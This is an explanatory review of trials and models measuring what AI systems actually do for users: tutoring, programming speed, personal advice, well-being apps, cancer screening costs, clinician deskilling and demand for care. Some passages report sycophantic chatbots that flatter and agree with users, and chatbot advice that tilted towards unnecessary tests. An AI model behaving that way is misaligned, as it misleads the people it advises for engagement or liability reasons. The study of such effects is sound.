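If that is right, a more accurate model would have raised practice scores further and left exam scores about where they were. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning gains between studies of GPT-4 and studies of the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 does better on reasoning benchmarks. This gives the idea some support, but the studies also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a real advantage for GPT-4.

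### Trials in which students learned more

Several trials from 2026 had better results. The table gives the difference between students with and without AI in standard deviations, so that readers can compare results from different tests.

| Trial | Students | Difference on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | −0.2 |
| Turkish high school, GPT Tutor | (same trial) | 0.0 |
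| Middlebury College, ordinary chatbot | 211 | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |
| 19 universities, AI designed by instructors | 7,200 | +0.32 |
| GCSE science, AI tutoring platform | 929 at the start | +0.33 |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the second trial in the table. Undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

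A chatbot without special safeguards can therefore help students as well as harm them. The difference may lie in what students asked for. At Middlebury, 56% of the students with access used AI to explain concepts, and 29% used it to draft text. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays than students without AI, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. This last comparison is very weak because students chose how to use AI and only 9% of users were in this group, which would be about seven people.

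The experiment also held study time roughly constant, with both groups working equally long on average, though students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes may stop studying.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied whole courses in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They helped instructors in applied science and maths subjects build whatever AI tools the instructors thought would suit their students. Many built coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, or tutors for exam practice, and some had students interview simulated managers or customers. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which a term later, then compared how much the two groups' exam scores had changed from previous years. Students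 could not use AI to answer the exams, which were mostly on paper and supervised.

The gain of 0.32 standard deviations is large for an educational intervention, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues credit the result to letting instructors design the tools, whereas researchers in earlier studies imposed one tool on everybody. This explanation is plausible, and two of the researchers from the Turkish experiment also took part in this trial. But no class received a standard tool, so the trial did not test whether instructors' designs work better than a good standard one.

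The trial on GCSEs, the exams that most English pupils take at 16, is less reliable. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares pupils who had access to a platform called Medly with pupils who revised as usual. Almost 31% of those who took the first test didn't take the second, and a higher share dropped out of the control group (33%) than the Medly group (28%). The comparison would be misleading if weaker pupils left one group and stronger pupils left the other.

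*StudentBench* (2026) turns the outcome into a benchmark by scoring AI tutors on how much students improve between a test before the tutoring and a test after it. On questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. However, the researchers had defined "equivalent" as a difference of no more than 0.25 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the whole benefit of AI in the other trials, so a human tutor could still be noticeably better. They also excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs, and those students might be the hardest to help.

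### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

At work, people normally keep the tool, so their performance with it is much closer to the outcome they care about, but it is difficult to measure. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the main features of the design. The programmers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

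The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A survey alone would therefore have suggested that AI sped them up.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 others.

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
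|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, ten of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI now seemed to save time, though neither of the new results was statistically significant. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, and METR thinks the true saving is larger than its estimates. It is also hard to measure how long a task took when the programmer did something else while an AI agent worked on it.

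Asking people is easier than measuring their outcomes, but they can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding that it slowed programmers down. The survey covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, but METR also doubts that the gains were as large as respondents reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

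METR has since tried giving all participants the same task, so that nobody can withhold tasks from the study. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the two models but doesn't show how much either helps an otherwise unaided programmer.

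### More code, but not as much more software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of coding, project management and meetings from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive after their firms adopted the tools, but the firms' output of finished software did not rise to match.

When programmers used AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The wait for scans was a similar bottleneck in LungIMPACT. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that programmers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software.

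Chen and Stratton did not assign the tools at random. Firms that adopted early may have been changing in other ways, and comparing adoption dates only partly corrects for this. Chen and Stratton also did not measure profit. The effect on profit could be smaller than the effect on output, since firms have to find customers for any extra software, or larger if they need fewer staff.

### Advice that people followed without feeling better

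The whole chain is easiest to see in personal advice, because one trial measured most of it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 British adults who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Most of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

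An automated filter checked every chatbot reply, and the researchers found possibly harmful advice in only 0.09% of them. Without the filter, about one participant in a hundred would have seen such a reply. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60% followed it.

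Their well-being did not improve as a result. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and related subjects into one score and compared the two groups.

| When | Well-being after discussing a problem, compared with hobbies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

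People who had spent 20 minutes on a problem felt worse than the control group at first, but talking about hobbies had cheered the control group up, so this difference does not mean that the advice upset people. By the second survey the difference had disappeared. In both groups, people who said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions felt better than those who had not, but they may have been more motivated or optimistic to begin with.

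Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. General well-being may also be the wrong outcome for judging some of the advice. Someone who took a sensible step towards a new job would probably not feel healthier or happier within three weeks, but might well be better off in a year.

Several of the same researchers tested longer use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to versions whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. People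 who used the warmer versions also became more attached to them, felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

After four weeks, emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Unlike the interval for treatment failure in Kenya, this one is narrow enough to rule out any worthwhile benefit, at least compared with a colder chatbot over one month. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either.

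### An app that did better against a waiting list

The results were different for Flourish, a well-being app for students. Its AI coach chats with users about their mood and suggests activities, many of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American college students to use the app at least twice a week or to wait for it. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those waiting for it, by 0.33 standard deviations, and over the trial they gained more in belonging and resilience. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with the app. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

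Flourish may have succeeded because it sent students back to other people, as Cachia and colleagues suspect. But it was also compared with a waiting list, which is much easier to beat than another chatbot. Students on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, while those with a new app may expect to feel better and so report that they do. In the two British trials, both groups had a chatbot, so their expectations were more alike and any benefit of simply having a conversation cancelled out. Flourish might have done no better than a chat about hobbies if it had been tested the same way.

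There are other reasons for caution. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The results for positive feelings, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and general flourishing all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so the evidence against chance is not very strong for any of them.

An AI that gives personal advice can also affect how users get on with other people, which a questionnaire about their own mood may miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that was sycophantic (tending to agree with users and flatter them), challenging or neutral, and a fourth group had no AI. The main finding was that, over time, the sycophantic chatbot made dealing with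 other people feel like more effort and less satisfying.

These effects may not appear in a single session. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use had more effect than the chatbot's knowledge of them on how close they felt to it and how useful and competent they found it.

### When users' impressions are wrong

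In several of these trials, users' satisfaction ratings did not track their outcomes. This matters because developers can collect such ratings from millions of users at almost no cost.

| Trial | What users thought | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | That they had learned as much as students without AI | Exam scores 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | That they had done better in the exam | No difference |
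| AI designed by instructors | No change in course evaluations | Exam scores 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| Programmers in early 2025 | That AI had saved 20% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Warm and cold chatbots | That the warm ones were more engaging | No difference in emotional health |

Users were too optimistic in most of these cases, but the university students' course evaluations did not reflect a real benefit, so evaluators can't correct ratings by lowering them all by a fixed amount. Users misjudge the effects partly because they never see what would have happened without the AI. A student who has just solved a page of problems with GPT Tutor knows how well that went, but not how well she would have done in the exam after struggling through the same page alone.

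In the first session of the four-week trial, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing.

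The measures sometimes agree. At Middlebury, students who used AI wrote better essays, enjoyed the work more and learned more. On average, their guess of how much AI had raised their test scores was close to the true figure, while students who had not used it guessed too high. Experience with AI may improve people's judgement of it in some settings, though it did not improve the programmers' judgement.

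### Whether AI helps novices cause harm

Safety researchers also study effects on users, to find out whether a model would enable an untrained person to do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. A model's high score on biology questions is not enough to show this, because a novice may fail to get the knowledge out of the model or fail to use it, as people in the Oxford trial did with medical advice. The most direct test is to randomly assign novices to work with a model or with ordinary resources such as web search, and compare how far each group gets on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Luca Righetti of METR wrote about the role of such trials in safety testing in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026).

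Trials that test whether AI increases people's dangerous abilities should be interpreted differently from trials of benefit. The best performers in the AI group matter more than the average, because a single capable and persistent person could cause a disaster, whereas a teacher choosing a tutoring tool can reasonably go by the average student. The absence of a significant difference is also less reassuring than in a trial of benefit. If a small trial misses a real increase in dangerous ability, a developer could release a model that it should have held back, which is worse than delaying a useful product because a trial missed a real improvement in exam scores.

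## Costs, skills and effects on whole populations

A trial that compares users with non-users for a few weeks can miss effects that fall on other people or appear later. Suppose a chatbot helps its users get the earliest clinic appointments, but the number of appointments stays the same. Other patients then wait longer, and the trial shows a benefit even though patients as a whole have gained nothing. Tier 6, the effect on society, covers these effects, along with the system's costs, its long-term influence on people's skills, and who gains from it.

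### What the extra health costs

Health economists compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. For an AI tool,

cost per QALY gained = (cost with AI − cost without AI) / (QALYs with AI − QALYs without AI).

*Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* describes a model in which software that selects people for heart-rhythm screening costs about £5,000 per QALY. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) generally regards £20,000 per QALY as good value.

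Few trials last long enough to measure lifetime costs and health, so economists usually estimate both by simulation. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated 100,000 women from their first invitation to NHS breast screening at age 50 until death. They compared the current system, in which two people read each mammogram, with three ways of using AI.

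| Who reads the mammogram | Extra cost per woman | Extra QALYs per woman | Net benefit per woman | Cancer deaths avoided per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people and AI | £72.79 | 0.00023 | −£68 | 54 |
| One person and AI | −£31.07 | 0.00019 | £35 | 39 |
| AI alone | −£159.55 | 0.00009 | £161 | 10 |

Adding AI to two human readers costs about £317,000 per QALY, far above the threshold. The other two options save money, so their ratios of extra cost to extra QALYs are negative. A negative ratio is hard to interpret because a tool that costs more and harms health also has one. Economists therefore calculate the net benefit, which here is £20,000 × extra QALYs − extra cost.

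The gains in health are tiny when averaged over every woman invited. The largest is 0.00023 QALYs, or about two hours of full health. The 95% confidence interval for AI alone runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094, so AI alone may not improve health at all. Hill and Roadevin still give it a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option, because even the largest plausible loss is worth about £15 per woman, a tenth of the money saved.

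That 100% covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model's assumptions. Hill and Roadevin had measurements of how AI changed accuracy, from a Swedish trial in which radiologists and AI read the same mammograms. They also had data, mostly from England, on attendance, survival and the cost of treatment. They assumed that

- the Swedish change in accuracy would carry over to Britain, which screens women every three years instead of every two;
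- the cancers AI finds are at the same stages, and as often harmless, as those found by current screening;
- women would be just as willing to attend;
- the AI's accuracy would stay the same for decades;
- a licence would cost £2.02 per woman screened, the price of a different product.

The price matters least, since AI alone remained the best option when all AI costs were doubled. The assumption about harmless cancers is more worrying. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that detecting the extra cancers in the MASAI trial was probably a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm.

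A single assumption can greatly affect a model's results. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI-supported screening gains 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women, more than 50 times the gain per woman that Hill and Roadevin found for one reader with AI. Swedish women start screening at 40 and go more often, which explains some of the difference. But Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer AI finds would otherwise have appeared between screenings. This assumption roughly halves the number of these interval cancers in their model. In MASAI's final results, published later, interval cancers fell by only 12%, which could have been due to chance.

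The savings in the Swedish model depend on the same assumption. The AI licence cost about as much as the hospital saved on reading, so almost all of the €59,320 saved per 1,000 women came from treating cancers at an earlier stage. Results also differ between countries. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI alone improved health the most but raised costs and caused many more false alarms.

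### Whether doctors lose skills

Doctors who get used to AI may do worse when they don't have it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

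The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

If the doctors really did lose skill, randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial whose control group consists of doctors who use AI on other days would compare only the 25.3% with the 22.4%.

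However, the study was observational and had no control group of clinics without AI. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. But these figures leave out screening colonoscopies, so total workload may have risen much less. A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation, and it would also account for the lower detection rate with AI, though that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and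 sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is not necessarily harmful. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. The Polish researchers responded that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle the question.

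*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The study counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
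| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the unadjusted odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting decline as large as the Polish one (0.70, also unadjusted) is unlikely.

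The two results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian researchers also did not count the smallest polyps, while the Polish doctors may have missed mainly minor growths. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have come to rely on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even reported better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. The evidence that AI erodes established skills is therefore weak. The Turkish students' lower exam scores are stronger evidence, but of a different problem, failing to learn a skill in the first place.

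### More visits, fewer visits or different care

Whether a chatbot increases demand for care depends on how many people would have sought care without it, as well as on its accuracy. The symptom chatbot with 90% sensitivity and specificity told 116 of 1,000 members of the public to go to hospital. Suppose everyone follows its advice. If 50 of the 1,000 would have gone without the chatbot, visits more than double, but if 200 would have gone, visits fall by 84.

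Surveys suggest that chatbots lead some people to skip medical visits and others to seek them. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a large American survey from late 2025 in which 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said it had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. In another survey, described in Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*, 40% of users said they had consulted a provider after asking a chatbot. Many of that 40% would have gone anyway, so the two figures cannot be combined into a net effect.

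Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a randomised experiment at a Chinese hospital to measure how offering patients a chatbot affected demand for tests and drugs. They offered it to half of the patients who had booked online with certain doctors and compared them with the same doctors' other online patients, across 11,666 visits. The offer raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23%, and lowered the share with any prescription by 4.6 points, from about 87%. Antibiotic prescribing fell by 1.5 points, and total spending did not change significantly.

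Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot. If access did not affect testing among the rest, it increased testing among users by about 16 percentage points (2.7 / 0.17).

These changes match the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Six widely used models gave advice that similarly favoured tests when the researchers sent them the same messages. Chen and colleagues think developers fear liability for a drug's side effects but do not pay for unnecessary tests. The experiment can't establish the developers' motives, but if the advice from all the popular models leaned the same way, it could change demand across a whole country.

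Doctors might also start treating all their patients differently after seeing some who have consulted a chatbot. To test this, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned a third of the doctors to a group whose patients never got access to the chatbot. These patients received much the same care as patients without access who saw the other doctors. However, only about one in twelve of the other doctors' online patients had used the chatbot, so this is a weak test of what would happen if most patients did.

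### Who gains and who pays

In the Chinese hospital, younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot, even though it was free. If it helps only those who use it, its benefits will also be unequal. But the cost of seeing a doctor can lead poorer people to use AI. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. The right comparator may therefore be no advice for many poorer users, while for richer users it is often a doctor. The same chatbot could help poorer users and harm richer ones, and an average over both groups would not show this.

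AI can also benefit individuals while leaving society worse off. Having two people and AI read each mammogram is the best of the four options for the woman being screened. But if the NHS gains one QALY for every £20,000 it spends elsewhere, the extra £72.79 this option costs could produce about 16 times as much health there. A chatbot that tells people to go to hospital at the slightest doubt may catch a few more emergencies among its users but make everyone else wait longer.

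In other cases, society benefits more than the individual. Using AI alone to screen women saves the NHS money but has little or no benefit for them. When a chatbot persuades a patient not to ask for an unnecessary antibiotic, most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Learning from systems already in use

Once everyone has a system, evaluators no longer have a control group. They can still use records to check how often people use it, what it costs, and whether its answers were right. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 consultations in Kenyan clinics where clinicians had used an LLM. The LLM had no visible effect on the clinician's decisions in 62% of them, including 362 in which the clinician did not act on helpful advice. The model cost about half a US cent per consultation. Such monitoring can also uncover a serious error that reviewers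 can trace to the advice. It can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the system, or detect a small increase in a common problem.

Waiting until after release to look for benefit can be expensive. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2021) describe an example in *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* The United States approved payment for computer-aided reading of mammograms in 2002, and sales rose quickly. Studies in 2007 and 2015 found that the software did not improve detection in practice, and hospitals can no longer claim a separate payment for it.

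In a staggered roll-out, clinics receive the system at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the control group. This avoids permanently denying anyone the system. A hypothetical trial could compare the share of patients who come back within two weeks at clinics with and without the system.

| | Before | After the first clinics get the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
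| First clinics | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Clinics still waiting | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

Two of the three points also appeared in clinics without the system, perhaps because the flu season had ended, so the system's effect was one point. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown an effect of three points.

The Polish clinics all introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021, too close together for this kind of comparison. If they had started several months apart, and detection had fallen in January at clinics that did not yet have AI, that would have been evidence that the suspension of screening caused the fall.

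The trial at 19 universities staggered the start by one term. That is long enough to measure exam results, but a loss of skill could take years to appear, so some clinics would have to wait much longer to start. Evaluators should stagger the roll-out by region to measure crowding, so that any extra patients go to hospitals in the same group.

Evaluators can also compare users' outcomes just before and just after a model update, because the system changes overnight while its users stay much the same. This works best for outcomes that respond within days, such as whether users book an appointment, but it can mislead if something else changes in the same week. Giving the update to randomly chosen clinics or users first is more reliable. Both methods show whether the new version is better than the old one, but not whether either is better than having no AI.

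Evaluators can make such comparisons more convincing by checking whether the groups differed before the change and after it was reversed. Chen and colleagues compared doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot with doctors whose patients did not, week by week. Rates of prescribing and testing followed the same trend in both groups before the experiment, began to diverge in its second week, and converged again after it ended.

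## How much benefit an accuracy score predicts

Before a trial, a developer or hospital often has little more than an accuracy score. To estimate the benefit from that score, they need four more numbers: how many users would have decided wrongly without the system, how often users follow its correct advice, how often they follow its wrong advice, and how often a changed decision changes the outcome. The score should measure the system's accuracy in conversation with users, which in the Oxford trial was far below its accuracy on written cases.

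### From 1,000 users to four who benefit

Right advice can improve the decisions only of users who would otherwise have been wrong, and wrong advice can worsen the decisions only of those who would otherwise have been right. Therefore

net benefit = (wrong unaided × advice right × right advice followed × outcome changes) − (right unaided × advice wrong × wrong advice followed × outcome changes).

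Suppose 1,000 people consult a symptom chatbot, and 30% of them would have made the wrong decision without it. The chatbot is right in 70% of conversations. When its advice differs from what users would have done, they follow 50% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. A changed decision affects the person's health in 10% of cases.

| | Wrong without the chatbot | Right without the chatbot |
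|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 700 |
| Advice could change their decision | 210 get right advice | 210 get wrong advice |
| They follow it | 105 | 63 |
| Their outcome changes | 10.5 helped | 6.3 harmed |

The net benefit is 4.2 people per 1,000. Someone who used the chatbot's benchmark score of 95% instead of the 70% would predict 13.2, more than three times as many, because using 95% lowers the assumed share of wrong advice from 30% to 5% and removes most of the estimated harm.

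Better benchmarks could correct part of this error. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) split the Oxford trial's fall from 95% to 34% into three steps. Accuracy fell to 83% when the models received a single message in a patient's words instead of a doctor's full description, and to 64% when they had a conversation. It fell the remaining 30 points between the conversation and the user's answer. A benchmark with realistic conversations can capture the first two steps, but only a study of users can measure the third. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each step depends partly on the order of the changes. None of the steps covers the formula's last factor, the effect on health.

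That last factor may well be smaller than 10%. At most about 4% of treatment errors in the Kenyan clinics led to a treatment failure, judging by the error and failure rates there. If the factor is 4% instead of 10%, the chatbot's net benefit falls to 1.7 people per 1,000.

The other factors matter too, though not always in the expected direction.

| Change to the example | Helped | Harmed | Net |
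|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Chatbot right in 80% of conversations | 12.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Users follow 60% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 12.6 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Users follow 50% of right and 20% of wrong advice | 10.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Only 10% of users wrong unaided | 3.5 | 8.1 | −4.6 |
| 50% of users wrong unaided | 17.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |

Helping users spot wrong advice improves the result, but increasing their trust in the chatbot has no net benefit here if they follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount. The same chatbot does net harm to a group that is already right 90% of the time, because it has many more people to mislead than to correct. It would have to be right in about 84% of conversations to break even with that group, compared with 58% in the original example.

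### When the chatbot and its users make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the chatbot is right equally often for users who would have been wrong and for everyone else. In practice, it may be wrong more often in the cases that users also get wrong. Suppose it is still right in 70% of all conversations, but in only half of those with the 300 users who would have been wrong. It then gives right advice to 150 of those 300 and wrong advice to 150 of the other 700. The chatbot helps 7.5 people and harms 4.5, so the net benefit falls from 4.2 to 3.0. If it were wrong for exactly the 300 users who would have been wrong anyway, it would correct nobody and the net benefit would be zero.

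If the chatbot were instead right for 90% of the users who would have been wrong, and still right 70% of the time overall, the net benefit would rise to 5.4. A system that is no more accurate than its users can therefore help them if it makes different mistakes and they can at least sometimes tell when it is right. Users' answers from before they saw the advice provide information about how much the mistakes overlap, which an accuracy score does not.

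Errors can also cluster in the most serious cases. If much of the wrong advice were false reassurance in emergencies, and following wrong advice therefore damaged health 20% of the time instead of 10%, the chatbot would harm 12.6 people and help 10.5.

### How many false alarms a correct warning is worth

The formula counts only how many outcomes change, but a missed emergency is much worse than a needless trip to hospital. Decision analysts account for this difference with a threshold probability. Let *P* be the gain from acting when someone has the disease and *L* the loss from acting when they don't. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the rule: act if the probability of disease is above *L* / (*L* + *P*). If catching one emergency is worth 19 needless trips, people should go to hospital when their chance of an emergency is above 1/20, or 5%.

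A test is useful only if its result could move someone across the threshold. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two limits from this idea. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower limit, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. For a chatbot with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a warning multiplies the odds of an emergency by nine and a reassurance divides them by nine. If the threshold is a 5% chance of an emergency, the limits are about 0.6% and 32%. Someone with a 40% chance should go to hospital whatever the chatbot's advice, because even after a reassurance the chance would be about 7%.

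Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, developed a way to score a test or model with this threshold. They, too, call the result net benefit, but it covers only the decision, not whether people follow the advice:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to profit, with correct warnings as income and false alarms as expenses. The threshold determines how many false alarms offset one correct warning. The symptom chatbot used by 1,000 members of the public correctly warned 18 of the 20 people with an emergency and gave 98 false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people, in emergencies caught, if everyone follows the policy.

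| One emergency caught is worth | Threshold | Nobody goes | Follow the chatbot | Everybody goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 needless trips | 20% | 0 | −6.5 | −225 |
| 19 needless trips | 5% | 0 | 12.8 | −31.6 |
| 500 needless trips | 0.2% | 0 | 17.8 | 18.0 |

The chatbot is the best of the three policies if catching one emergency is worth between about 5.4 and 441 needless trips. Most people's preferences probably fall within that range.

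Even a test that misses most cases can be useful. In an example by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have a dangerous prostate cancer, and a second test detects 40% of these cancers with a specificity of 90%. If a doctor is willing to do ten biopsies to find one such cancer, using the test has a net benefit of 3 cancers per 100 men, compared with zero for biopsying every man. If the doctor is willing to do twenty, biopsying every man is better, with a net benefit of 5.3 cancers per 100 men, compared with 3.5 for the test.

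A prediction model can also rank patients well and still do harm. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing a model's predicted risks by ten. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks people with the disease above those without it. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

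A more effective treatment changes this calculation by lowering the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, only people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% should take it. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. When acting on a correct warning gains nothing, as in the CA125 trial, *P* is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so even a perfect test has no net benefit.

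### Information that changes no decision

*A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan, 2026) estimates the effect on outcomes directly and distinguishes two kinds of effectiveness. A test has explanatory effectiveness if its result helps to predict who will benefit from a treatment, beyond what doctors already know about the patient. It has pragmatic effectiveness if using the result to choose treatments improves patients' outcomes on average.

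The second quantity depends entirely on patients whose treatment changes:

average gain = share of patients whose treatment changes × average gain among those patients.

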